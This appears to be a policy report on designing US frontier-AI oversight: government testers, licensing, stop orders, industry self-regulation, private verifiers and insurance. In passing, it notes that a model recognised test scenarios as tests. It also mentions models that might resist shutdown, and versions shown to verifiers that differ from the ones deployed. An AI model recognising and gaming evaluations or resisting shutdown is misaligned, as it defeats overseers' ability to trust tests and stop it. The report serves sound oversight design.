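SAFE would have government evaluators test models before both internal and external deployment. That meets a request in a September letter to the Senate from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. SB 53 does less about internal use, requiring large developers to send summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from such use to the state. The EU Act's duties depend largely on a model reaching the market.

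The law needs to define "internal deployment" carefully. A government test would be pointless when an engineer at Corvane types a few questions into a half-trained model, but the risk is already serious if Corvane lets a thousand copies of the model write and run code on its network overnight. The law could require the test when a company first lets a model act on its systems without a person approving each step. Companies would then have to record when this happens, and inspectors could check the records.

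The regulator also has to review changes made after release. Corvane might adjust its model every week, and a full review each time would occupy the regulator with trivial fixes. But some small changes can matter, such as giving the model a new tool or removing a filter. Each change could go through a short standard test, and get a full review only if it raises the model's score for dangerous capabilities by more than a set amount.

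SAFE would also give the regulator powers that aren't tied to a particular model. According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISSI could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model. It could also require a set level of human oversight. The aim is to control recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Hashim thinks these powers would in effect let CAISSI ban fully automated AI research.

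Limits on inputs seem easier to enforce than limits on capability. An inspector can count chips and read electricity meters, whereas there is no agreed unit for measuring capability. But a cap on chips would not limit the capability a company gains from a much better training method, which automated research might produce.

### Who tests, and how many testers it takes

FRONTIER and MONITOR would leave the testing to private verifiers. SAFE would use public employees, which is more expensive for the government but keeps the results from depending on a commercial relationship. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a private system would have to start from scratch. It adds that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent.

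*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein et al., 2024) compares nine auditing regimes from other industries and recommends a mixture of public and private auditing. Public bodies would take part directly in the tests that matter most for safety, especially "white-box" tests, in which the tester can examine a model's internal workings, and "grey-box" tests, which give partial access. These tests involve secrets that companies do not want to share with a private firm, and verifying a developer's claims is expensive. Private firms under public supervision could do "black-box" tests, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, and audit management and security, where other industries already have experienced auditors.

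AISI's success in getting past developers' safeguards is the best reply to the common objection that governments lack the expertise, but AISI tests with the developers' consent. A regulator that can block a product worth billions will face hostile lawyers as well as hard technical problems, so it needs people who can defend a test result in court.

To estimate how many testers the regulator would need, suppose five developers each submit six models a year and each test takes 30 days, the maximum in President Trump's June order.

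5 developers × 6 models × 30 days = 900 days of testing a year

900 ÷ 365 ≈ 2.5 models under test at any time

If each test needs a team of 20, the regulator needs about 50 testers on an average day. But developers often release models at about the same time in response to each other, and if all five submit one in the same month, the regulator needs 100. Testing a separate version before internal use would double both figures. The regulator also needs incident investigators, lawyers and people to monitor models after release, which brings the total to perhaps 200 or 300.

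The result is sensitive to the assumptions. With three models a year from each developer and teams of ten, about a dozen testers would be enough on an average day. A staff that small would probably have to rely heavily on the developers' own tests. Stein and colleagues reach a similar range by drawing on fields such as nuclear safety and the life sciences. They estimate that a large jurisdiction like the EU or the United States may need hundreds of staff.

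CAISI's budget of $10 million a year would not cover that. At $250,000 for each employee's salary, benefits and office, it would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing power.

### What standard a model must meet

Test results can determine whether a model may go on sale only if someone has decided what result is good enough. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal standard. SAFE would have the government set one, and in the September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies treat such a standard as the minimum for any federal law.

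Congress could define the kind of disaster it wants to prevent and leave the technical thresholds to the regulator. Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July bill, defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. SB 53 uses the same figures. Courts can apply a numerical definition more easily than a phrase like "unacceptable danger", but it excludes a lot of harm. If a model helped criminals steal $5,000 from each of 100,000 people, the harm would be $500 million, half the threshold. The July definition also covered only particular kinds of incident, such as help with biological or chemical weapons.

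The regulator would then have to connect such a disaster to a test. Medicines regulators do this routinely, which is one reason officials spoke of an "FDA for AI". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a company to show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. The company agrees in advance what its trials will measure, such as the share of patients alive after five years. The FDA reviews the results, approves the drug for stated uses, and can withdraw it if later evidence is bad.

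The burden of proof is the part of this system most worth copying. A drug company has to show that its product is safe enough, because it has the data and makes the profit. If the government had to prove danger instead, Corvane would benefit from running fewer tests.

The comparison with drug approval is weaker on measurement. Doctors broadly agree that five-year survival matters, and a trial measures it directly. Claude Mythos Preview completed three of ten simulated attacks, but nobody knows how many real attacks to expect from a model with that score, or whether a score of four should keep it off the market. The FDA can also weigh a drug's benefit against its harm because doctors prescribe it for particular illnesses. That is harder for an AI model, which people may use both to write wedding speeches and to look for security flaws. Anthropic also reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5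 had sometimes recognised test scenarios as tests, which a drug cannot do, and this makes a good score from such a model less reassuring.

A drug also stays the same after approval, since the manufacturer normally needs the FDA's permission to change the formula. AI developers continually change their models and the software around them, and users discover abilities that the developers missed.

The most serious difference between AI models and drugs is internal use. An experimental model can write software and reach other computers before the company sells it to anyone, whereas an experimental drug harms nobody while it is in storage. Medicines law addresses a similar problem, because patients in trials take drugs that the FDA has not approved. A company must file an application before it first gives a new drug to people, and it can normally begin 30 days later unless the FDA imposes a "clinical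 hold". An AI regulator could use the same procedure before a developer first lets a model run unsupervised on its systems. The developer would submit its test results and security plan, and the regulator would have 30 days to object.

A regulator could begin with release standards that do not depend on predicting real attacks. It could require that a model's safeguards withstand a fixed number of hours of expert attack, that the developer can detect a stolen copy, and that the developer can shut down every running copy within a set time. Inspectors could check these requirements now, and the regulator could replace them as measurement improves, though meeting them would not prove that a model is safe.

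### Who may stop a model

Under MONITOR's licensing system, Corvane loses sales for every week that the regulator delays its licence. If the regulator only has the power to issue stop orders, Corvane may release the model unless it receives one, so the public bears the risk of delay instead.

Many legislators will find a licence too slow. The FDA's target for reviewing a standard application is about ten months, and for most new drugs that period starts only after a 60-day filing period. Many AI models would be superseded before a review that long ended. The usual remedy is a deadline, but legislators must still decide what happens if the regulator misses it. If the law then treats the model as approved, a government can defeat the system by understaffing the regulator. The Institute for Security and Technology makes the same point about requirements to test before release, which are only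 as effective as the testers' capacity allows. If the law instead treats the model as refused, a regulator without the funding to finish its reviews in effect bans new models.

A workable compromise would keep the most capable models off the market until the regulator decides, but let all others proceed after 30 days. The regulator could also allow a release in stages, with cyber defenders getting a model before the general public. Testing can begin during training, so that much of it is finished when the developer wants to launch. Users would still wait longer for models that find software flaws or help with research.

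According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), SAFE would also allow the government to issue emergency orders to stop a model that poses "a serious and immediate danger". The July FRONTIER bill had a similar power for imminent catastrophic risks, but Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that it still left developers to decide whether to release a model that posed a serious threat. A model that makes it somewhat easier to design a pathogen, for example, may be very dangerous even though no official could show that an attack is imminent. SAFE would cover this case too, because it combines emergency orders with an ordinary power to block a release.

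Penalties have to make defying the regulator worse for a developer than obeying it. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a summary of the July bill, lists civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day and criminal liability for wilful violations. Ten million dollars was about a quarter of Anthropic's daily revenue in February, so a rich developer could have paid the fine for a while and kept most of its income. The threat of prosecution would probably have influenced its managers more than the fine.

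SAFE's liability rule adds pressure from outside government. If a Corvane agent broke into a hospital's network during a test, the hospital could hold Corvane liable even if nobody at the company had intended the break-in. Writing about a separate policy blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability for severe harms would attach consequences to a developer's other duties, provided the law includes no blanket exemption. Legislators should be careful with any clause that protects a developer because its model passed the regulator's test. Such a clause would encourage companies to cooperate, but could also leave victims without compensation when the test missed something.

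An order is useful only if the developer can carry it out. Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have introduced a bill to require a kill switch, a guaranteed way to shut a system down. The Office of Rep. Lieu argues that in June the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's models. It also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring a kill switch. People readily support an off switch when nobody mentions its drawbacks, so the poll is weak evidence of how they would judge a licence requirement. A kill switch works only for models on computers that the developer controls.

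### Appeals, and the fear of abuse

The most serious objection to giving a regulator the power to stop a release is that a government may misuse it, as the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests. All three bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss. An official there might delay Corvane's model because the company's chief executive criticised the president, and cite national security as the reason.

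The June directive stopped two models without any AI statute, so leaving the power to stop a release out of the law would not remove this danger. A law that set clear grounds for a stop, required written reasons and allowed an appeal would give developers more protection than they had then.

The July FRONTIER bill is one example of such protection. A developer that received a stop order could have asked for a fast administrative hearing, at which the Commerce Secretary would have had to justify the order. The developer could then have gone to the federal district court in Washington and on to the appeals court. Congress would have received every order and a report twice a year on how the department used the power. The bill also made this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That clause was meant to prevent a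 repeat of June, but an official could still have restricted a model under export law by giving a different reason. Trahan has since revised the bill, including its section on state law.

The burden of proof should depend on whether the model has already been released. Before a release, the developer should have to show that the model meets the standard, because it knows far more about the model than the government does. Halting a model that people already use disrupts hospitals and businesses as well as the developer, so the government should have to justify the halt. In both cases the model can stay off the market during a short appeal, because a court can compensate a company for a wrongful delay but cannot take back a model that has spread.

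A developer refused a licence would very likely argue that the licensing law violates free speech. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), a federal appeals panel accepted that argument against export licences for publishing encryption software, in part because the rules gave officials too much discretion and provided too little court review. The full court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding precedent. A law with fixed criteria and deadlines would stand a better chance of surviving such a challenge.

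Developers can appeal orders that are too severe, but appeals do nothing about favouritism. If the secretary ignores a dangerous model because its maker is a political ally, there is no order for anyone to appeal. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), a case about the FDA, the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Under licensing, each approval is a formal, recorded decision that someone harmed by it may be able to challenge. A law based on stop orders could get some of the same benefit by requiring the regulator to publish a decision on every model it examines, including those it allows. The regulator could leave out details that would help attackers.

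### Who pays for the regulator

A regulator with 250 staff and its own computing power might cost $100 million a year, ten times CAISI's budget. If five developers split that equally, each would pay $20 million, or about 0.14 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue at the February rate. The companies can clearly afford this, so the harder problem is preventing their funding from giving them influence over the regulator.

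Drug companies have paid fees to the FDA since 1992, and the fees now cover more than half the cost of reviewing human medicines. The money let the agency hire more reviewers and decide faster. But Congress has to renew the programme every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry, which gives companies a regular chance to press for faster reviews. A levy on AI developers with no expiry date and a rate fixed in statute would avoid that negotiation.

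Fees for each review have drawbacks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission bills applicants by the hour, which makes a slow review expensive for the applicant and gives the agency little financial reason to hurry. A fee per model would also tempt developers to describe a new model as an update. A levy on revenue would avoid both problems and cost a small company little, but it would raise less in a downturn, when developers might also be cutting their safety teams, so the regulator would need a reserve.

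Even a large levy does not guarantee the regulator its money, because Congress can order an agency to collect fees and still limit how much it may spend. The statute would have to let the regulator spend the levy without a yearly vote, and require public accounts and regular audits so that legislators can see where the money went.

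## Handing the checking to an industry body, licensed private verifiers or insurers

Congress could also leave most of the checking to private organisations. One advantage is that they can pay staff more. The staffing estimate for a public regulator was based on $250,000 a year per employee, while Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, puts a good AI engineer's annual pay at roughly $1 million. Congress does not let civil servants earn that much, but it has repeatedly set up government-supervised private bodies that can pay market rates.

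By 2026, American policymakers were considering an industry body that polices its own members, private verifiers licensed by the government and hired by developers, and compulsory insurance.

| | Industry body | Licensed verifiers | Insurers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the goals | The body, with its government supervisor's approval | The government, at least in theory | The legislature sets the required cover, and insurers add their own conditions |
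| Who checks | The body's staff | A verifier that the developer chooses | The insurer, or engineers it hires |
| Who pays | The industry | The developer | The developer, through its premium |
| Who can punish | The body, subject to appeal to the supervisor and the courts | The verifier withholds a certificate, and the government can revoke the verifier's licence | The insurer raises its price or refuses cover, and courts award damages |

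The industry's money reaches the checker in every column, so a lot depends on what the checker loses by being lenient.

### How FINRA works

A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. The usual model for AI is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a non-profit that regulates American brokerage firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it.

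A brokerage firm that wants to sell shares to the public practically has to join FINRA. FINRA's staff draft rules, such as what brokers must tell clients about fees, and submit them to the SEC for approval. FINRA's examiners then inspect the firms. If a broker hid fees from retired clients, FINRA can fine or expel the firm, which can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

The SEC originally meant to stay in the background while the securities industry regulated itself. William O. Douglas, its chairman in the late 1930s, wanted the government to "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, self-regulation left gaps, and Congress expanded the SEC's authority over the industry's rules in 1975.

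Even that did not prevent a serious failure. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, had not properly policed the Nasdaq stock market, which it owned. Dealers had kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at investors' expense, and they had undue influence over the association. The SEC made the association give outsiders a larger role in running it.

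FINRA's board now has 11 public seats, 10 industry seats and one for its chief executive. On 2 November 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two seats, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). FINRA argues that the old conflict of interest ended when the association gave up Nasdaq in 2006, and that its professional staff control enforcement. The point about Nasdaq is fair, but the request also shows that an industry can try to regain its majority on a regulator's board thirty years after losing it.

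Critics have long called FINRA lenient. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites Brad Bennett, a former enforcement chief, who said that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. A consultancy found that FINRA labelled no firms "restricted" in its first year with the power to do so, although the consultancy counted at least 13 that qualified. The consultancy advises law firms that sue brokers, so its count may be too high, but the finding that FINRA labelled no firms does not depend on its judgement.

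PIABA's *FINRA One Pager* (2026), from an association of investors' lawyers, quotes Hester Peirce, a former SEC commissioner, as saying that FINRA lacks mechanisms comparable to those that make government regulators answer to Congress, the president and the public. In Bovens's terms, FINRA is a forum that holds brokers to account but is itself only weakly accountable to another forum. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us*, concludes from the financial record that such bodies can play a narrow role in AI but cannot replace public oversight.

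### Hassabis's proposal and the White House version

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a FINRA for AI on 14 July 2026. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, described a standards body that would work as follows:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks, and any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as "Frontier-class".
2. Developers voluntarily share such models for review up to 30 days before release.
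3. The body tests them with federal agencies and national laboratories, looking for dangerous skills in cyberattack and biology and for signs of deception.
4. Once the tests have proved "effective and robust", a model must pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.

Industry would provide most of the money. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

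Kahn reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who rarely agree, both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former White House adviser who has generally opposed licensing, preferred it to direct government regulation. Developers may like the plan because it would make their rivals take the same precautions, and because it would be voluntary at first. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked for "a clear and precise roadmap" from the voluntary stage to the compulsory one. Hassabis gave no date and did not say who would decide that the tests had been shown to work. Tests will always have flaws, so if the companies had a say in that decision, they could keep the system voluntary for years by pointing them out.

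Like President Trump's June order, the plan sets the review period by counting back from a model's release, so it doesn't cover internal use. Thomas would also require models for internal use to pass the tests.

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. According to the story, which Claims Journal (2026) reprinted, the new regulator would report to the SEC, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing the proposal. The plan was partly a response to companies' complaints about June's improvised controls. The story did not say what the regulator would test, who would fund it or what the SEC would do. The SEC knows how to supervise an industry body, but as Thomas notes, it lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to judge tests of hacking or biology.

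On 3 September, the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) described the plan as reportedly still under consideration. The plan seems to have stalled after that. The White House accord of 29 September centres on each company's own controls and the auditor it hires.

### What a FINRA for AI would have to settle

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy considered the FINRA model reasonable but listed five problems that the July proposals left open.

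- Independence: developers would fund their own evaluator, much as bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds.
- National security: a body that tests every unreleased model would discover state secrets and become a prime target for spies, which FINRA never was.
- Legitimacy: allied governments may reject standards from an American body that industry funds, and the public may distrust one that ignores jobs and privacy.
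- Access and talent: developers decide what to show for each release, and they employ most of the people who could test it.
- Measurement: models outgrow benchmarks, and a certificate describes a model as it was on one day.

Their main remedy is to divide the work and the money. Companies would pay for shared testing tools, but only neutral funds would pay for the standards. Research institutes and civil-rights organisations would run the evaluations. Each company would sign an agreement that ties several years of funding to access, including to unreleased models, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. Nguyen and colleagues do not say where the neutral money would come from. Philanthropists can lose interest, and an annual vote in Congress would give politicians leverage over the standards.

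Another difficulty is that an AI body would have few members. FINRA regulates thousands of firms, so it can anger any one of them without putting much of its budget at risk. An AI body would have about five large members, and if they shared the cost equally, one angry member could threaten a fifth of the budget. Thomas would instead charge the companies that sell computing power. This would spread the cost, but Google is both a large seller of computing power and a frontier developer.

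Thomas would also have independent governors outnumber industry governors by two or three. A candidate for an independent seat would need a majority in each group, so that neither could pack the board. He expects rivalry between developers to help, because some developer will always benefit from strict enforcement of a particular rule. That is plausible when a rule costs Google more than it costs OpenAI, but if all five developers would save money by weakening the test for internal models, none would have a reason to object.

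### Public power in private hands

A private body that can keep a model off the market exercises a power that normally belongs to the state. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, American courts let private organisations help with regulation only if a public official keeps the final authority.

Whether a private regulator is lawful can depend on the details of its government supervision, as horse racing shows. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the law that empowered a private authority to regulate racing safety, because the Federal Trade Commission, which supervised the authority, could not change its rules. Congress gave the commission that power within weeks. The same court later also objected to the authority's enforcement powers, while two other appeals courts upheld the law. In 2025 the Supreme Court told the lower courts to reconsider.

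FINRA has had similar trouble. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, the federal appeals court in Washington concluded at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC reviewed the case. An AI body that wanted to ban Corvane's model might likewise have to wait for a government agency to review its decision.

The Cato Institute argues that loose government supervision of the private body may be unconstitutional, while close supervision would bring back the delays that the body was meant to avoid. It therefore proposes several private evaluators, each supervised by an agency that already knows the field. The federal cybersecurity agency might supervise one for hacking, and the health department one for biology. CAISI (now CAISSI) would set a common minimum standard. A federal agency would either make any decision to block a model itself or review the decision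 before it took effect.

This division fits the case law, and competing evaluators might well find better tests. But a general-purpose model can help someone carry out a cyberattack or develop a pathogen, so Corvane would need to satisfy two evaluators under two agencies. It is also unclear who would look for a danger outside both fields, such as a model that resists being shut down.

A private board has the advantage that the president cannot dismiss its members, a protection federal regulators lost in June 2026. Congress could easily remove this advantage by letting the government appoint them. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court treated the board that oversees the auditors of listed companies as part of the government, although the statute called it a private corporation, and struck down its members' double protection from dismissal. The president would still control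 the agency that supervises the private body and has to approve its rules.

### The antitrust problem

Antitrust law generally bars competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. If OpenAI and Google agreed to delay their next models by six months, a court could find an illegal restraint of trade even if the delay made everyone safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' defence that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings.

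Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders had illegally agreed to slow AI development by publicly supporting a slowdown. The statements seem weak evidence of this, because each executive may only have been asking for regulation, and American law generally lets competitors lobby the government together. But a company lawyer who reads the complaint may still tell the safety team not to meet its counterparts at other companies. Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

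If an industry body coordinated a slowdown, that would be an actual agreement, so Hassabis's plan needs protection from antitrust law more than the executives' statements do. Government supervision can provide some of that protection. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had made its members cut their private telephone lines to a Texas dealer without giving him a hearing. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied, partly because the SEC had no power to review the exchange's action. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court let the exchange fix its members' commissions because the SEC actively supervised the rates.

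Thomas wants Congress to write an antitrust exception for safety coordination. Until it does, he suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act, which lets officials sponsor voluntary agreements that are exempt from antitrust liability. Either exception should cover only tests and delays that the supervising agency has approved, not agreements about prices or customers. Competitors may collude when they own the body that polices them, as the Nasdaq dealers did.

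### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets would replace the single industry body with several competing private regulators. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and licenses regulators that can show how they would achieve it. Every developer must hire one but may choose which. The government checks the regulators' results and takes away the licences of those that fail.

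Letting developers choose their verifier is meant to produce better methods. A verifier that finds a cheap and reliable way to detect a stolen copy of a model would win clients from one that uses a slow method. But Corvane might also choose a verifier because it asks fewer questions. The government has to be able to tell whether a verifier is winning clients with better methods or with fewer questions, yet the scheme exists because the government lacks expertise.

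Hadfield and Freedman accept in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that only a government can set a minimum standard that binds everyone, decide who is liable for harm, and grant or withdraw licences. Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes laws based on licensed private verification.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposed a voluntary scheme. A developer certified by a licensed private body would gain protection from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) over its customers' misuse of its models. If a criminal used Corvane's certified model to empty a pensioner's bank account, the pensioner could sue the criminal but not Corvane. Ball wanted to spare developers from rules that juries set case by case, years after the event. In exchange, the public would get checks that no statute required at the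 time.

The exchange works only if developers fear lawsuits. In The Dispatch's *Don’t Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, Anton Leicht pointed out that developers would have less reason to seek the certificate if legislators made liability law clear and fair. He also doubted that a distant lawsuit would restrain people who believe their next model will transform the world, and warned that officials who hand the work to private bodies may stop learning about the technology. The first two objections are much weaker if the law makes verification compulsory, as the FRONTIER Act would, but the third is not.

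### SB 813 and the states that followed

California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have put a similar exchange into law. The state attorney general would have licensed the private bodies, and developers that met their standards would have received protection from tort liability. A committee held the bill back in 2025, and LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that it failed in the 2026 session.

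Connecticut passed a more cautious law that spring. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), the state's consumer protection department will run a pilot from October 2027 to March 2031 and may approve up to five verifiers. Companies choose whether to take part. A verified company that is sued over an injury or damaged property may show the court its certificate if the certificate covered that kind of harm. The certificate does not help the company in enforcement actions by the state. A company also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a repair the verifier required.

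This reward is much smaller than California's shield would have been, and a victim can still win. The commissioner can also revoke a verifier's approval if a serious defect in its methods let through a model that causes the harm it was checking for. This gives verifiers a reason to try to prevent accidents as well as keep their paperwork in order.

The Connecticut law is weaker in how it sets safety goals. Fathom describes a framework in which the state sets the goals and verifiers work out the technical criteria. Under the Act, however, each verifier's application proposes which risks it will check, what level of risk is acceptable and how to measure it, and the department approves or rejects the application. A verifier that hopes to sell to developers has a reason to propose a level they can meet. The department must run the pilot "within available appropriations", so it may not have anyone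 who can recognize when that level is too lenient. It must also evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only fifteen months after the start, when there may be no accidents to learn from.

Virginia has told a state commission to study the model. Hadfield and Freedman describe an Ohio bill that falls between California's shield and Connecticut's certificate. Under the bill, a court would presume that a verified developer had taken reasonable care. The injured person would have to prove otherwise, which could be difficult without ever having seen the developer's records.

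### When a lenient pass pays

LawAI's main objection to these schemes is that the developer usually chooses and pays its verifier, which tempts the verifier to be lenient. Suppose a verifier has four clients, each worth $25 million in future fees, so its licence is worth $100 million. Corvane, one of the four, will switch verifiers unless this one passes a model that failed a test. The verifier loses $25 million if it refuses, but if it agrees and the government finds out, it loses its licence and the full $100 million.

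$25 million ÷ $100 million = 25 per cent

If the chance of detection is below 25 per cent, the lenient pass pays. Above that, the verifier does better by being honest.

The threshold falls to 10 per cent for a verifier with ten such clients and rises to 50 per cent for one with two. It would be high in frontier AI, because about five large developers would be divided among several verifiers. A verifier with a single client loses its whole business if it is strict, so it would earn as much from honesty as from leniency only if detection were certain. If the two-client verifier faced a $200 million fine as well as the loss of its $50 million licence, the threshold would drop from 50 to 10 per cent, provided the verifier could pay the fine.

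The calculation leaves out conscience and reputation, which may keep many verifiers honest. It also leaves out delay, which weakens the incentive to be honest, because a manager may collect a bonus this year for a pass that the government questions in five years.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses evolutionary game theory to study how a government should reward private regulators. In the model, companies and regulators gradually copy whatever strategy earns the most. A company can build AI safely or recklessly, and a regulator can invest in good detection methods or save the money. Paying regulators a bounty for each reckless company they catch tends to fail in the model, because companies behave safely when they face a thorough regulator, which then catches nobody and earns no bounty. Regulators then stop investing in detection, and recklessness becomes profitable again.

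The paper recommends always paying regulators unless the government discovers that they missed something they should have caught. A regulator then earns money even when its client behaves well, and has a reason to keep its methods up to date. The result comes from equations rather than observations of real regulators, and it relies on the government being able to discover the misses, which again requires public testers who can repeat some of the regulators' work.

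The certification of medical devices in Europe shows what can happen when checkers compete for clients. The maker of a breast implant could choose and pay any of dozens of private certifiers. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, hired TÜV Rheinland of Germany, which certified its quality system from 1997. For years PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. TÜV normally announced its visits, and PIP's staff hid the evidence beforehand. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusually frequent ruptures. By then around 300,000 women had received PIP implants.

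PIP deceived TÜV, and the case does not prove that TÜV was lenient to keep a client. But a certifier that made surprise visits and tested implants off the shelf would have been more expensive and more annoying to clients than its competitors. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make such visits or examine devices unless they had evidence that something might be wrong. More direct evidence of competition came in 2012, when reporters from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph posed as the makers of a fictitious, badly designed hip implant and found certifiers willing to help them get it onto the European market.

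The EU has since made unannounced inspections compulsory, so that no certifier can win clients by leaving them out. A law on AI verifiers should also require unannounced inspections and let verifiers examine the models actually running on a developer's computers. Otherwise Corvane could prepare a well-behaved version for the verifier and run a different one overnight.

### Compulsory insurance

LawAI would replace hired verifiers with insurers, because an insurer that misjudges a developer has to pay for the damage. Developers would have to carry liability insurance. They would still choose and pay their insurer, but the insurer would have its own reasons to inspect them, charge more for weak safeguards and refuse the worst risks. Car insurers already do some of this, and LawAI cites safety training and devices that monitor how a customer drives. If a developer could not legally operate without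 cover, a refusal from every insurer would stop it as effectively as a regulator's order.

Suppose an insurer charges Corvane a premium of $25 million and promises to pay damages of up to $500 million.

$25 million ÷ $500 million = 5 per cent

If Corvane has more than a 5 per cent chance of causing a claim for the full amount, the insurer expects to lose money, even before its own costs. An insurer that judges Corvane too leniently has to pay if there is an accident, even if no government inspector ever notices the mistake, so its incentives are better than the verifier's.

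But an insurer has to know whether the chance of a catastrophe is 2 per cent or 20. Car insurers learn from millions of accidents, but there have been no AI catastrophes to learn from. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that insurers often cannot see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers priced the risk without building ways to verify their customers' security. Compulsory insurance for frontier developers could at least include a right for insurers to inspect them. But insurers compete for clients, and after several years without large claims they might cut premiums and ask fewer questions.

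Insurance also works only where the developer is liable. Hadfield and Freedman point out that insurers cannot price AI risk without clear liability rules, which only a government can supply. The SAFE AI Act's rule on unintended actions would provide one such rule. Ball's protection from tort claims would instead shield developers from liability for customers' misuse, leaving them little of that risk to insure.

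The most serious difficulty is that the damage could far exceed the insurance coverage. If Corvane's model causes $50 billion of damage, the insurer pays its $500 million, Corvane pays until it is bankrupt, and the victims bear the rest. The insurer loses the same amount whether the damage is $500 million or $50 billion, so it has little reason to spend extra on preventing the larger disaster.

American nuclear law deals with this through layers of coverage. Each plant operator must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about anything beyond that. Sharing the cost gives every operator a reason to care about the others' safety. Five AI developers could form a similar pool, but with so few members, each would owe a large share of a very large sum.

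Investors could also take on some of the risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could make catastrophe bonds a condition of a developer's licence. Investors would put, say, $1 billion into a separate fund, and the developer would pay them regular interest for taking the risk. If a defined catastrophe happened, the fund would pay for the damage and the investors would lose their money. Because the money is set aside from the start, the fund could pay even if the developer went bankrupt. But someone has to define the catastrophe in advance, and the fund would pay nothing for a disaster that did not fit the definition.

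Trout (2024) proposes that the state insure against disasters that private companies cannot cover. Developers of models above a certain size would have to join and pay a fee based on their risk, so the government could charge safer developers less. The government would then have to judge each developer's risk itself, which is the job private checking was meant to do for it. Trout also accepts that even a government could not pay for an existential catastrophe. Because no premium or bond can compensate people for that, somebody needs the authority to refuse a model's release beforehand.

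## Auditors and resident examiners: access to the company, and who pays

Officials who can refuse a model's release and insurers who set premiums both need evidence from inside the company that built the model. An auditor collects this evidence by checking the company's claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information, and usually leaves when the audit is done. A resident examiner works inside the developer with continuing access like an employee's. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outsiders this kind of access, though no law required it or set its terms.

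### What an outsider needs to see

Suppose Corvane claims its new model cannot guide an amateur through an attack on a hospital's network. An auditor with an ordinary customer account cannot confirm the claim, though she can disprove it by getting the model to give that guidance.

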